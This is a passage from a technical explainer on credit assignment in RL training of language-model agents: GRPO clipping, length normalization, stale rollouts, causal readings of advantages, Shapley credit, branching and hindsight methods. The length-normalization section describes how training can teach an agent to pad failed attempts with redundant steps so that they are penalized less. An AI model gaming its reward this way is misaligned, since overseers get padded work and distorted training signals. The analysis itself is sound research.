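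Shao and colleagues blame clipping, a safeguard GRPO inherits from an earlier method. Training often makes several updates on the same batch of rollouts. For each token, the program divides the probability under the current policy by the probability under the policy that generated the rollout. With the usual setting, a token with positive advantage no longer contributes to the update once this ratio exceeds 1.2. A token that starts at a probability of 0.05 reaches this ceiling at 0.06, while one that starts at 0.9 can never reach it, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Common behaviours therefore have more room to grow than rare ones. If this explanation is right, clipping would favour a redundant action that the model already takes often.

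Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the random-reward training and reached a different conclusion. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens at any time. They estimated that the ordinary learning signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Accuracy often rose even with clipping switched off, and sometimes fell with it on. These results are strong evidence against clipping as the main cause of the gains.

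Clipping did change how varied the model's answers were. The policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over different answers, fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Chen and colleagues also proved that random rewards can change the entropy without clipping. The changes to the policy average to zero, but individual updates still move it, and the entropy depends partly on the squares of those changes, which don't cancel. In their model of a choice between two options, entropy falls on average if both probabilities lie between 0.176 and 0.824, and rises if the choice is more lopsided. By the same reasoning, an agent that re-reads half the time would tend to drift towards re-reading either more or less often, with neither direction favoured. The effect is proportional to the square of the step size, so small steps keep it small.

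It remains unclear why accuracy rises under random rewards. Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage, which they measure as the credit that correct answers should have received but did not. But by their own formula, correct answers lose all of that credit on average. If 12 of 16 answers are correct, proper rewards would give them a total credit of 3, and the average loss under random rewards is also 3. A smaller loss may explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they improve. The gains also vary between models. Shao and colleagues mostly found none in the Llama and OLMo families, whereas Chen and colleagues found them in a Llama model that had already learned from a stronger reasoning model. Chen and colleagues also cite work by Oertell and others in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes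 did harm.

### Dividing by the length of the rollout

The GRPO objective, as Yuan and colleagues write it, divides each rollout's contribution by the rollout's length. Lafuente-Mercado (2026) explains in *ARCA* that without this division, long rollouts would have more influence just because they contain more tokens. But the division interferes with the cancellation, because a redundant step makes the rollout longer and so reduces the credit or blame for every step in it.

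Let each step of the repair example stand for one token. If the agent re-reads before the fix, the rollout has three steps instead of two. Re-reading receives 0.6 / 3 = 0.2 in a success and −0.4 / 3 ≈ −0.133 in a failure, which still averages to zero. The trouble starts when the agent can re-read after the fix:

| Situation | Credit for submitting at once | Credit for re-reading first |
|---|---|---|
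| After the right fix | 0.6 / 2 = 0.3 | 0.6 / 3 = 0.2 |
| After a wrong fix | −0.4 / 2 = −0.2 | −0.4 / 3 ≈ −0.133 |

Training discourages re-reading after the right fix, because it earns less than submitting at once, but encourages it after a wrong fix, where it is penalized less. An agent that can tell when it has gone wrong would learn to add redundant steps to its failed attempts. This effect is systematic, and a larger group does not reduce it.

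Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, removes the division by length. Descriptions of GRPO itself also differ on whether to divide by length. Chen and colleagues write the objective as a plain sum over tokens, which gives the two options in each row of the table the same credit, so the effect disappears. To find out whether a training run rewards padding, one has to check which version the software uses.

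### Out-of-date rollouts

The proof also requires the rollouts to come from the policy being updated. Li and colleagues describe how this fails in asynchronous training, where many rollouts run in parallel. Short rollouts finish first, and training on them updates the policy while long ones are still running under the old version.

Return to the agent that may re-read after the right fix, with +0.6 for either option. Suppose it re-read half the time when it generated the rollouts, but the current policy re-reads 60 percent of the time. For the current policy, ∇ log π is 0.4 when the agent re-reads and −0.6 when it doesn't, so the average push is

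0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (−0.6) = −0.06

After a wrong fix, where both options receive −0.4, the push is +0.04. The effect of the upstream state no longer cancels out, so the warning about misdirected updates holds even for the average update.

Weighting each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one restores the balance at that step, but does not correct for the changed probabilities of the other steps in the rollout. Li and colleagues point out that a full correction needs the product of all the ratios, which varies too much to use in long rollouts, and that GRPO instead clips each token's ratio separately. If 200 tokens each have a ratio of 1.01, no ratio is near the clipping limit, but their product is about 7.3.

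They identify a related mismatch that matters particularly for re-reading. An agent with a long history often works from a shortened or summarized version of it, while the training program recomputes the probabilities of its actions from the full history. If the shortened version no longer contains a file, re-reading that file is useful and deserves the credit it gets from a later success. But the full history still contains the file, so the update teaches the model to re-read a file it can already see.

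### Habits that spread from useful checks

Even with perfect records, a neural network may carry a habit from one situation into another, because the same parameters control its behaviour in both. In the variant where the agent has not yet read the file, reading it raises the probability of the right fix from 0.4 to 0.7. Suppose half of all tasks are like this, the agent has already read the file in the other half, and the network does not distinguish between the two. A single parameter then sets the probability of reading in both, currently 0.5. The average push on that parameter is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.075 in the first half of the tasks and 0 in the second. The overall average is positive, so the agent learns to read the file in both situations.

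This differs from credit inheritance because each action receives the correct credit on average. Even a perfect estimator would not prevent it, because it would assign zero advantage to re-reading a known file, which does not counteract the updates from tasks where reading helps. The habit stops spreading only if the network learns to tell the situations apart, which requires a training signal such as a penalty for the extra step. An increase in re-reading after training therefore doesn't show that inherited credit was responsible.

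### Why redundant steps persist without any misplaced credit

A zero advantage also does not change existing habits. If a model starts out re-reading files in half of its attempts, perhaps because it learned from human programmers who do the same, exact credit does not lower that rate. The agent may still re-read half the time after its success rate has risen from 0.4 to 1. Redundant steps in a trained agent may therefore be habits from before reinforcement learning.

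Discounting gives the agent only a weak reason to stop. With a discount factor of 0.95, the extra step reduces the expected return by 5 percent, from 0.4 to 0.38. This difference of 0.02 is small compared with the variation in individual returns, which fall between 0 and roughly 1.

To see how many rollouts it takes to notice such a loss, compare the average return of n rollouts with re-reading and n without. The variance of one return is about 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(2 × 0.24 / n). For a loss of 0.02 to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.01, and

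n = 0.48 / 0.01² = 4,800

This means 4,800 rollouts for each option, or 9,600 in total. The same ratio of signal to noise determines how quickly the policy gradient learns. If the agent re-reads in half of its rollouts, the accumulated push against re-reading takes about 9,600 rollouts to reach twice the typical size of the accumulated noise. If re-reading instead lowered the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.35, about 750 rollouts per option would be enough.

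Whether 9,600 rollouts is a lot depends on how well the network generalizes. With a single prompt and eight rollouts per update, reaching that total takes 1,200 updates. But many tasks offer a similar choice, and a network that treats them alike can combine the evidence from all of them. *FORKGRPO* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 64 prompts per update and scored 32 completions for each, or 2,048 in total. If every completion contained the choice to re-read, five updates would exceed 9,600. Generalization can spread a useless habit, but it can also speed up its removal once the habit lowers the return. A length penalty lowers the return more than a mild discount does.

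### Measuring the credit inside successful rollouts

Jia and colleagues measured how often a segment of a successful rollout had made success less likely. They used a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills in the missing words. During training it filled them in from left to right, so at any point in an answer the earlier text was fixed and the later text was still unwritten. They estimated the value at the start of an answer and at up to three later points by having the model write eight continuations from each point and averaging their rewards. The credit for a segment was the change in value from its start to its end.

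In the first ten training steps on grade-school mathematics problems, about 1 to 5 percent of the segments in successful rollouts lowered the estimated value. GRPO would still have given these segments positive credit, because it assigns a single advantage to the whole rollout. The opposite error was more common. About 8 to 38 percent of the segments in failed rollouts raised the estimated value, and GRPO would have given them negative credit.

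The figures are rough. When Jia and colleagues compared estimates from eight continuations with estimates from 32, the two agreed on the direction of the change 92.3 percent of the time. The error rate of nearly 8 percent is larger than the 1 to 5 percent of segments counted as harmful, so some of those segments may have been harmless. More importantly, the measurement counts harmful segments, not redundant ones. The estimates cannot identify redundant segments because a useful segment also leaves the value unchanged when the model solves the problem every time. The mathematics answers also contain nothing like a household agent's trips between rooms, so the low percentage does not contradict the much higher share of unreasonable actions in *ProAS*.

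To show that inherited credit changes behaviour, an experiment would have to count redundant steps throughout training and compare the count with that of a run that used more accurate credit. Shao and colleagues did part of this for a different behaviour, tracking code-writing over time under rewards that could not favour it. Their figures show that a habit can become more common without deserving its credit, but code-writing was helpful, unlike a redundant step, and the result came from one family of models.

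Jia and colleagues compared the accuracy of two versions trained with the same sampling procedure, one with credit for whole continuations only and one with additional credit for individual segments. After ten updates, averaged over five runs, the first solved 89.69 percent of the problems and the second 90.31 percent. More accurate credit therefore improved accuracy by only 0.6 points, on a task that the model already did well. They also prove that segment estimates can describe each segment's contribution more accurately than a shared advantage can, but they state that this does not guarantee better training performance.

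## What the size of an advantage does and does not show about cause

Jia and colleagues treated the change in value over a segment of text as that segment's contribution to the answer. Researchers also use advantages outside training to find the steps that made an agent succeed or fail. The definition of the true advantage supports this practice. But many of the advantages that training programs compute are poor estimates of the true advantage, and even the true advantage measures only one kind of causal importance.

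### The case for a causal reading

In statistics, the causal effect of a treatment is the difference between the outcome with that treatment and the outcome that another treatment would have produced. An agent usually has many other actions, so it is unclear which one to compare with. Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, compare each action with what the agent normally does in the same state. The effect of action a on the return R is then

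E[R | s, a] − E[R | s] = Q(s, a) − V(s) = A(s, a)

which is the true advantage. The +0.6 for the right fix therefore has a causal meaning. Writing that fix raises the chance of success by 0.6 compared with what this agent usually does at that point.

The advantage also leaves out later rewards that the action did not affect. Pan and colleagues describe a chain of choices in which going up earns a reward of 1, going down earns 0, and no choice affects the later ones. With 128 choices and an agent that goes up half the time, going up first has an action value of 1 + 127 × 0.5 = 64.5, and going down first has 63.5. Nearly all of both values comes from later choices. The advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, and they stay the same if the agent learns to go up at every later step.

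*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) uses the advantage to measure the importance of steps in a language model's written reasoning. In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to check its work. The advantage showed a difference between the two checks that was not apparent from their very similar wording. The first check had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The second uncovered a sign error in the position of a point and raised that chance from about 52 to about 94 percent.

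*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) derives an advantage by comparing a model trained by reinforcement learning to its reference model. In failed runs of multi-agent systems, this score located the step containing the error almost as accurately as a method trained specifically to do so. This is some evidence that advantages can help find important steps, but the score estimates the advantage under an optimal policy, which may differ from the advantage under the policy that produced the failure.

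### When an estimate has a causal meaning

Pan and colleagues restrict their interpretation to settings where the agent observes the full state and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. To see why, suppose that half of the programs in the repair example are easy, with a 0.7 chance of the right fix, and half are hard, with a 0.1 chance. The average is still 0.4. The agent can tell them apart and re-reads the file for 80 percent of the easy programs and 20 percent of the hard ones, although re-reading helps with neither. If we ignore the difficulty, the success rate after re-reading is

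0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58

and re-reading seems to have an advantage of 0.58 − 0.4 = +0.18. No number of extra rollouts would correct this. We would have to compare programs of the same difficulty, or make the agent re-read at random.

The estimate must also use the value of the state in which the agent took the action. An average for the whole prompt is enough only if we treat the whole attempt as one action. *Back to the Definition* (2026) makes this point about GRPO. If the prompt is the state and the complete response is the action, then the reward is the action value and the group's mean estimates the state value. GRPO's 0.6 for a successful repair, before division by the standard deviation, is thus a reasonable estimate of how much better that attempt was than a typical one, but it can't be used to judge any single step.

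Finally, the estimate must average over enough continuations, all from the policy being studied. Du and colleagues had the model finish its answer 50 times from the end of each step. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of up to √(2 × 0.25 / 50) = 0.1, which is also the smallest effect they wanted to count. The jump from 52 to 94 percent is far larger than that. But a response can contain hundreds of steps, and if we tested each of 300 useless steps at the usual 5 percent level, about 15 would look important by chance. Du and colleagues therefore looked for lasting shifts in value across many neighbouring steps and counted a shift only if they were at least 95 percent confident that it exceeded 0.1.

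### Skill and luck in a single return

Most advantage estimates in training use one return per action. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, show what such a return contains. They treat the environment as a second player, "nature", whose moves determine which state follows the agent's action. Nature's moves have advantages too. If B stands for the value of the state that actually followed, minus the average value of the states that could have followed, then without a discount

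R = V(s₀) + Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) + Σₜ B(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The return is the average return plus the agent's advantages, called skill, and nature's advantages, called luck. For example, if a lottery ticket has one chance in ten million of winning a million dollars, its expected return is 10 cents whichever numbers the buyer picks. The winner's choice of numbers therefore has an advantage of zero, and the remaining $999,999.90 is luck.

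In the repair example, suppose again that the right fix passes an unreliable test only nine times in ten. The value at the start is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the value after the right fix is 0.9. If we count the test result as nature's move, two rollouts with identical actions divide up as follows:

| Part of the return | Tests pass | Tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Re-reading | 0 | 0 |
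| Right fix | +0.54 | +0.54 |
| Submission | 0 | 0 |
| Luck | +0.10 | −0.90 |
| Return | 1 | 0 |

The fix has a true advantage of +0.54 in both rollouts, but GAE with an exact critic and λ = 1 would estimate it as 1 − 0.36 = +0.64 in the first and 0 − 0.36 = −0.36 in the second. The second estimate alone would make the correct fix look harmful.

The "skill" term in this equation includes the effect of the agent's own random choices. The agent writes the right fix only four times in ten, but when it does, the whole +0.54 still falls under skill. The +0.64 of credit that re-reading inherits in the first rollout is therefore mostly skill from a later step, and only 0.10 of it is luck. If the environment had no randomness, the luck would disappear, but re-reading would still inherit credit from the later step.

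The noise can be much larger than the advantage. In the chain of 128 choices, the 127 rewards after the first choice have a combined standard deviation of √(127 × 0.25) ≈ 5.6, about eleven times the first choice's advantage of 0.5. Pan and colleagues trained agents on such a chain, where they could calculate the true advantages. They found that GAE's estimates were inaccurate and that the error fell only slowly as the policy became less random. Even so, GAE improved the policy faster early in training than their own method, which later overtook it. An estimate can be poor evidence about a single action and still be good enough for training, because errors average out over many rollouts.

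To help judge this, Wang and colleagues use the share of the variation in returns that comes from the choice of action. In the variant of the repair example where the agent has not yet read the file, reading it raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7. The two options have advantages of +0.15 and −0.15, so the variance of the advantage is 0.15² = 0.0225. The variance of the returns is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Reading the file is clearly useful, but the choice explains only 9 percent of the variation in returns.

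### Necessary actions with zero advantage

As we saw, the submission in the repair example is necessary but has a true advantage of zero, because the agent always submits. If it instead submitted the right fix with probability p and otherwise gave up, the value after the right fix would be p, and the advantages would be:

| Probability of submitting | Advantage of submitting | Advantage of giving up | Difference |
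|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | +0.01 | −0.99 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The difference between submitting and giving up is 1 in every row, but how surprising the submission is changes. Training moves the agent down the table, since an action with a positive advantage becomes more common and its advantage then shrinks. In the last row, the agent never gives up, so no rollout would show that giving up has an advantage of −1, and we would have to prevent the submission to learn that it matters.

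A small advantage can therefore mean that a step was useless or that the agent was going to take a step of that kind anyway. Du and colleagues recognize that a step can have a low advantage because the answer is already "overdetermined", but they conclude more than their measurements support. They classified a response as "high throughout" if they were confident that the model's chance of success was above one half from the first step onwards. Switching on a small model's "thinking" mode, in which it writes much longer reasoning, raised the share of such responses from 24 to 61 percent. They conclude that more problems were effectively solved before the response began, but they measured the early chance of success by letting the model write out the rest of its reasoning each time. A person who reliably does long division on paper also has a high chance of success before writing anything down,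 but still needs the paper. Testing whether the reasoning was superfluous would require making the model answer without it.

### A different policy gives a different advantage

An action's advantage depends on how often the agent takes it, as with the submission, and on what the agent does afterwards. If the agent reads the unread file 90 percent of the time instead of half the time, the value is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67, and the advantage of reading falls from +0.15 to +0.03. Reading still raises the chance of success by 0.3, and only the average it is compared with has changed. If the agent gets better at repairs, and succeeds 95 percent of the time after reading the file and 90 percent of the time without it, reading matters less because it raises the chance of success by only 0.05.

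Pan and colleagues argue that advantages are nonetheless more stable than action values. In a simplified version of the video game Breakout, the advantages changed less than the action values from one policy update to the next. Pan and colleagues expect less stability in tasks where each action leads to a separate set of possible futures. Software repair may often be like this, since an early decision about which file to edit can determine most of what follows. An advantage measured early in training may then be a poor guide to which actions matter once training is finished.

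### Sizes from different prompts

GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes sizes hard to compare even if everything else is in order, because the same success receives a different number depending on how many other rollouts in its group succeeded. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the prompt's whole update equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average direction of the successes and that of the failures. For eight rollouts:

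| Successes | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Multiplier of the whole update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |

A lone success receives the largest advantage, but its group has a smaller multiplier than a group split evenly between successes and failures. The size of an advantage is therefore not even a reliable guide to how strongly the prompt as a whole changes the policy.

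The size of an advantage also depends on group size. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the advantage of a lone success about three times larger in a group of 8 and roughly ten times larger in groups of 64 to 128. If it were the only success in its group, the same attempt at the same prompt would receive an advantage of 2.65 in a group of 8 and 7.9 in a group of 64.

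Converting these numbers back requires knowing more than the group size. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that, excluding groups in which all rewards are equal, the estimated advantage of a success is too low on average for hard prompts and too high for sufficiently easy ones. If the agent succeeds one time in ten, the normalized advantage of a success should be 3, but in a group of eight the estimate averages 2.1 and cannot exceed 2.65. If the agent succeeds nine times in ten, the advantage should be 0.33, but the estimate averages 0.45.

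When all the rewards in a group are equal, no step receives any credit. Bay and Yearick calculate that this would happen in 44 percent of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 math problems with recorded success rates.

### Two searches, either of which is enough

Even exact advantages can differ from other reasonable measures of causal importance. Suppose an agent needs one fact, and either of two searches would find it. The agent makes each search independently with probability 0.5, then answers. The reward is 1 if it has found the fact and 0 otherwise. In one episode, it makes both searches.

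At the start, the agent has a 0.75 chance of making at least one search. After the first search, success is certain, so the first search has a true advantage of 1 − 0.75 = +0.25. The second search cannot raise the chance of success, so its advantage is 0.

If we remove either search from the finished episode and keep the other, the agent still has the fact, so neither search was necessary on its own. If we remove both, the agent fails. Someone who judged each step by replaying the episode without it would conclude that both searches were useless.

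A third method uses the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. We start with no searches, add them one at a time and record how much each addition raises the return. Whichever search we add first raises the return by 1, and the other raises it by 0. Each search's Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders, which is one half.

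| Method | First search | Second search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True advantage | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Removing one search and keeping the other | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, compared with no search | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

All three rows are correct because they measure different aspects of cause. The advantage measures how much each search improved the agent's prospects at the time, given that it might search again later. Removing a search shows whether the episode would have failed without it. The Shapley value divides credit for the whole success between the searches, assuming the alternative was not to search at all.

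The advantage is the appropriate measure for training, because there is no reason to encourage another search once the agent has the fact. In an account of why the agent succeeded, the zero for the second search reflects only the order of the searches, since either could have found the fact equally well. An engineer who wants to shorten the episode needs to know that either search can be removed but not both, which none of the rows shows.

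### The SkillLuck test

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, propose four requirements for causal credit:

- *Causal admissibility*: an action that did not cause the outcome receives zero credit.
- *Causal power*: an action that caused the outcome receives some credit.
- *Causal normality*: an action receives more credit when the alternatives to it were more probable, so an action that the agent would have taken anyway receives less.
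- *Causal effect scaling*: given the same alternatives, an action with a larger effect receives more credit.

The SkillLuck test checks whether a method can separate the agent's contribution from chance. The agent acts at random, and its first action selects one of two routes. On the skill route, the last action decides the reward, which is 1 for one choice and 0 for the other. On the luck route, a coin toss decides the reward whatever the agent does. The actions in between have no effect on either route.

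The last action on the luck route should receive zero credit. Of the methods tested, only the advantage and the paper's own Shapley-based method gave it zero. The paper also requires the first action to receive more credit when it leads to a success on the skill route than when it leads to the luck route. The advantage fails this requirement. An agent that acts at random earns 0.5 on average on either route, so the first action has an advantage of 0 whichever route it selects.

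Whether this is a mistake depends on the purpose. For an agent that still chooses its last action at random, the skill route is no better. Once the agent has learned the right last action, the skill route is worth 1 and the luck route 0.5. If it still picks a route at random, choosing the skill route has an advantage of +0.25 and choosing the luck route has an advantage of −0.25. The advantage reflects the benefit of the skill route only after the agent can make use of it. Li, Lee and Bareinboim want credit to reflect what an action makes possible in combination with the other actions of the episode.

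Their method replaces some of the actions in an episode with alternatives, simulates what would have followed, and divides the difference in return among the actions by Shapley's rule. Consider a version with only the two actions that matter, where the coin is tossed as soon as the agent enters the luck route and the alternatives come from the agent's own random policy. In a successful episode on the skill route, the first action receives 0.125 and the last 0.375. On the luck route, the first action receives 0.25 after a win and −0.25 after a loss, which averages to 0. A success on the skill route therefore earns the first action more credit than the luck route does on average, as the test requires. But a failure on the skill route gives the first action −0.125, so for an agent that acts at random, the first action's credit averages 0 on that route too, in agreement with the advantage. A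 lucky win also gives the first action twice as much credit as a skilful success does, so the Shapley calculation does not remove luck from every episode.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim judge that Direct Advantage Estimation, Pan and colleagues' method, partly meets the first requirement and fails the other three. The submission example supports their verdict on causal power, since a necessary action gets zero advantage. Their verdict on normality seems too harsh, because the credit for submitting in that example falls as the agent becomes more likely to submit, as normality requires.

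The paper's own method gives the submission no credit if the alternatives come from the agent's policy, as they do in training. Replacing the submission with what the agent would usually do gives another submission, so the difference is zero. The paper defines a cause relative to a chosen baseline policy, and its experiment in DoorKey shows how much that choice matters. DoorKey is a small grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which takes 13 steps. When the baseline is an agent that acts at random, nearly every step receives similar credit, because nearly every step has to be right. When the baseline is an agent that can already navigate but ignores walls, picking up the key and opening the door still receive credit, but the steps after the door receive almost none.

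The shares of the two searches also depend on what the agent does when we remove the first search. The one-half shares assume that the second search stays the same. In the simulation of Li, Lee and Bareinboim, the agent chooses again once its situation has changed. The shares are then 0.75 and 0.25 compared with no search. Compared with the agent's own policy, they are 0.25 and 0, the same as the advantages. A Shapley value is relative, like an advantage, and a reader needs to know the alternatives and the rules of the simulation to interpret it.

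### What to ask about a large advantage

Before calling a step important because it has a large advantage, a reader can ask the following questions in order.

1. Does the number belong to the step? If every step of the rollout has the same number, as in GRPO, it describes the whole attempt, and we can conclude nothing about the step.
2. What were the chances before and after? "From 52 to 94 percent" is informative, whereas "+2.65" may mean only that one rollout in eight succeeded. It also matters what the chance refers to. Du and colleagues mostly measured the chance that the model would reach the same final answer as before, so a step that led it firmly to a wrong answer would also count as important.
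3. How many continuations does the estimate average over, and how many steps did someone search through to find this one? A number that comes from a single return, like GiGPO's large credit for cleaning the pot, is weak evidence.
4. Did the agent know something that the comparison leaves out? If it tends to take this step when the task is easy, the step may only be a sign of an easy task.
5. Which policy does the estimate describe? If the agent has trained further since then, someone should measure the advantage again.
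6. Could another step have done the same job? If removing the step alone changes nothing, try removing it together with any other step that could have replaced it.

A step that passes the first five questions probably did change this agent's chance of success, but only the sixth tests whether the step was necessary for success in that episode. An advantage near zero doesn't show that a step was unnecessary, because the agent may never omit it. Making the agent do something else at that point tests whether it can still succeed without the step.

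## Comparing an action with what would have happened otherwise

One way to judge a step is to rerun the agent from just before it and from just after it. If the program repair succeeds equally often from both points, the re-reading made no difference. Some training methods run this comparison directly, while others estimate it from rollouts they already have, which takes less compute but needs stronger assumptions.

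### Restarting the agent before and after a step

*Branching* runs several continuations from the state before an action and several from the state after it, then subtracts the average returns:

Â = (mean return from the state after) − (mean return from the state before)

VinePPO, a 2024 method for training language models on mathematics problems, replaced the critic with continuations sampled from partial solutions. Restarting from a partial solution is easy because the state is just the text written so far. Restarting a software agent also requires a saved copy of its files and running programs.

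In the repair example, both averages approach 0.4 for re-reading, while for the right fix they approach 1 and 0.4. The differences between them approach the true advantages, 0 for re-reading and 0.6 for the right fix. This holds even when branching starts from a single successful rollout, because the outcomes of the new continuations do not depend on whether that rollout succeeded.

The error is large with few continuations. By the earlier formula, 8 continuations on each side give the difference a standard error of √(2 × 0.24 / 8) ≈ 0.245. The two averages for re-reading would be equal only 20 percent of the time. They would differ by at least 0.25 in 44 percent of cases, equally often in either direction, so a useless step would often look useful or harmful. Even with 8 continuations, the noise is smaller than that of a single return, which would differ from the exact value by about 0.49.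 Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 192 continuations on each side.

The state after one step is also the state before the next, so each state needs only one set of continuations. Sharing them links the errors of neighbouring steps. If chance makes the average after the re-reading too high, the re-reading looks better than it is and the next step looks worse by the same amount. Long tasks still require many extra turns. In a 64-turn software repair, running 8 continuations from every turn would add about 260 times as many turns as the original rollout contains, if each continuation ends at turn 64.

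RTPO, the method of Li and colleagues, also branches at every turn but compares the branches with one another. It first generates one complete rollout, used only to supply starting points. Beginning at the last turn, it restores the saved environment and generates a group of "sibling" rollouts, each of which chooses its own action and runs to the end. A sibling's advantage is its return minus the siblings' average return. RTPO updates the policy on that turn, then moves back one turn and generates new siblings with the updated policy.

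All siblings start from the same state, so differences in earlier steps don't affect the comparison. Chance in later steps still does, because each sibling has only one return. A sibling that re-reads the file and then writes the right fix receives an advantage of about 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 for re-reading, the same as in the step part of GiGPO.

Training the last turn first can reduce this noise. Suppose the agent has learned to write the right fix 95 percent of the time before training reaches the earlier turn. Re-reading then receives only +0.05 credit in a success and −0.95 in a failure. Because failures are now rare, the standard deviation of the credit falls from 0.49 to 0.22.

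In tests with an 8-billion-parameter language model, RTPO averaged 61.7 on eight mathematics and question-answering benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 53.7. The 8-point gap is about 15 percent of GRPO's score. Li and colleagues report a 21.5 percent improvement because they subtracted GRPO's percentage gain over the untrained model from RTPO's. RTPO also changes how training handles shortened histories and out-of-date rollouts. To isolate the effect of credit, the researchers gave every method the full history. RTPO then averaged 79.1 percent on four mathematics benchmarks, and ARPO, another branching method, averaged 78.2 percent.

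Across the eight benchmarks, the RTPO agent made 2,251 tool calls and the GRPO agent made 660, so there is no sign that RTPO taught the agent to use tools more sparingly. Some of the extra searches may have helped, since RTPO scored 11.5 points higher on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the RTPO agent made 482 calls and the GRPO agent made 59, but RTPO's accuracy was only one point higher. Nobody tested the calls individually, so we don't know how many were redundant.

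### Working backwards from the outcome

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed hindsight credit assignment in 2019 as a way to avoid the extra rollouts. It compares π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes an action, with h(a | s, outcome), the probability that it took the action given how the rollout turned out. If successful agents re-read the file no more often than agents in general, re-reading did not contribute to success. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

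h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s) = P(outcome | s, a) / P(outcome | s)

The right side is the factor by which the action changed the chance of the outcome. A program can estimate the left side by training a model on finished rollouts to predict which action the agent took.

One version of the method multiplies the return by 1 − π/h. A later method, discussed below, uses h/π − 1 instead. For a success in the repair example, the numbers are:

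| Action | π | h, given success | 1 − π/h | h/π − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-read | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Right fix | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Wrong fix | 0.6 | 0 | – | −1 |
| Submit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The factor 1 − π/h gives the three steps of the successful rollout exactly their true advantages, without any averaging over further rollouts.

This estimator is less accurate after a failure, because the return is then 0, which makes the credit 0 whatever the factor. A wrong fix therefore never receives its correct credit of −0.4. If a single parameter controls the choice between the fixes, the average push towards the right one is 0.144 instead of the correct 0.24. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues warn in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that the estimator is biased in many relevant environments.

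The estimator is biased in our example because one action, the wrong fix, makes passing the tests impossible. If a wrong fix could pass one time in a hundred, the average would be correct, but only because each rare pass would give the wrong fix a credit of −39.6. The estimator would then be extremely noisy instead of biased.

Another version of hindsight credit uses a later state as the outcome, which works badly if that state records what the agent did. A language-model agent usually has its whole history in its context, so the final state shows whether it re-read the file. If it did, the hindsight probability of re-reading is 1, so h/π − 1 = 1/0.5 − 1 = +1, and the re-read again gets credit for the success. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the method reduces to REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient that credits every action with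 the full return that follows it.

Their own method, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), uses the reward as the outcome. A reward of 1 reveals that the repair succeeded, but not whether the agent re-read the file. COCOA multiplies each later reward by the contribution coefficient

w = h(a | s, reward) / π(a | s) − 1

and applies the result to every action the agent could have taken, including those it did not take. A successful repair therefore also makes the wrong fix less likely. Since the reward arrives in 40 percent of rollouts, the average credit is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 for the right fix, 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4 for the wrong one and 0 for re-reading. These are the true advantages, and COCOA reaches them without the bias of the return-based version.

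The chosen outcome must contain everything needed to predict the reward. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the estimate is then unbiased if the coefficients are exact. They also prove that adding information to the outcome never reduces the noise in a simplified task with rewards only at the end and learning only at the first step. The reward itself is the least noisy choice of outcome, and the full state is the noisiest. An intermediate choice, such as the object that produced the reward, is useful when different objects give the same reward.

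### Learning the hindsight probabilities

Training has to estimate h, and h changes whenever the policy does. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) tested the state-based method on Atari games with neural networks. A direct implementation made almost no progress because the policy could not learn until the hindsight model had learned something, and that model learned slowly.

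An undertrained model could also ruin the policy. Suppose the model always predicts the same action probabilities, regardless of the outcome. A positive return then pulls the policy towards those probabilities, which does limited harm. A negative return pushes the policy away from them, and the policy can end up always choosing the action to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

Alipov and colleagues built the current policy into the hindsight model, so that it had to learn only how the outcome changes the probability of each action. Before training, h equals π, so no action gains credit. They also replaced the raw rewards with a critic's prediction errors, so that negative totals would not persist. The revised method outperformed a standard critic-based method on games such as BeamRider, where many actions precede a reward without causing it. The improvement depended on accurate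 hindsight probabilities.

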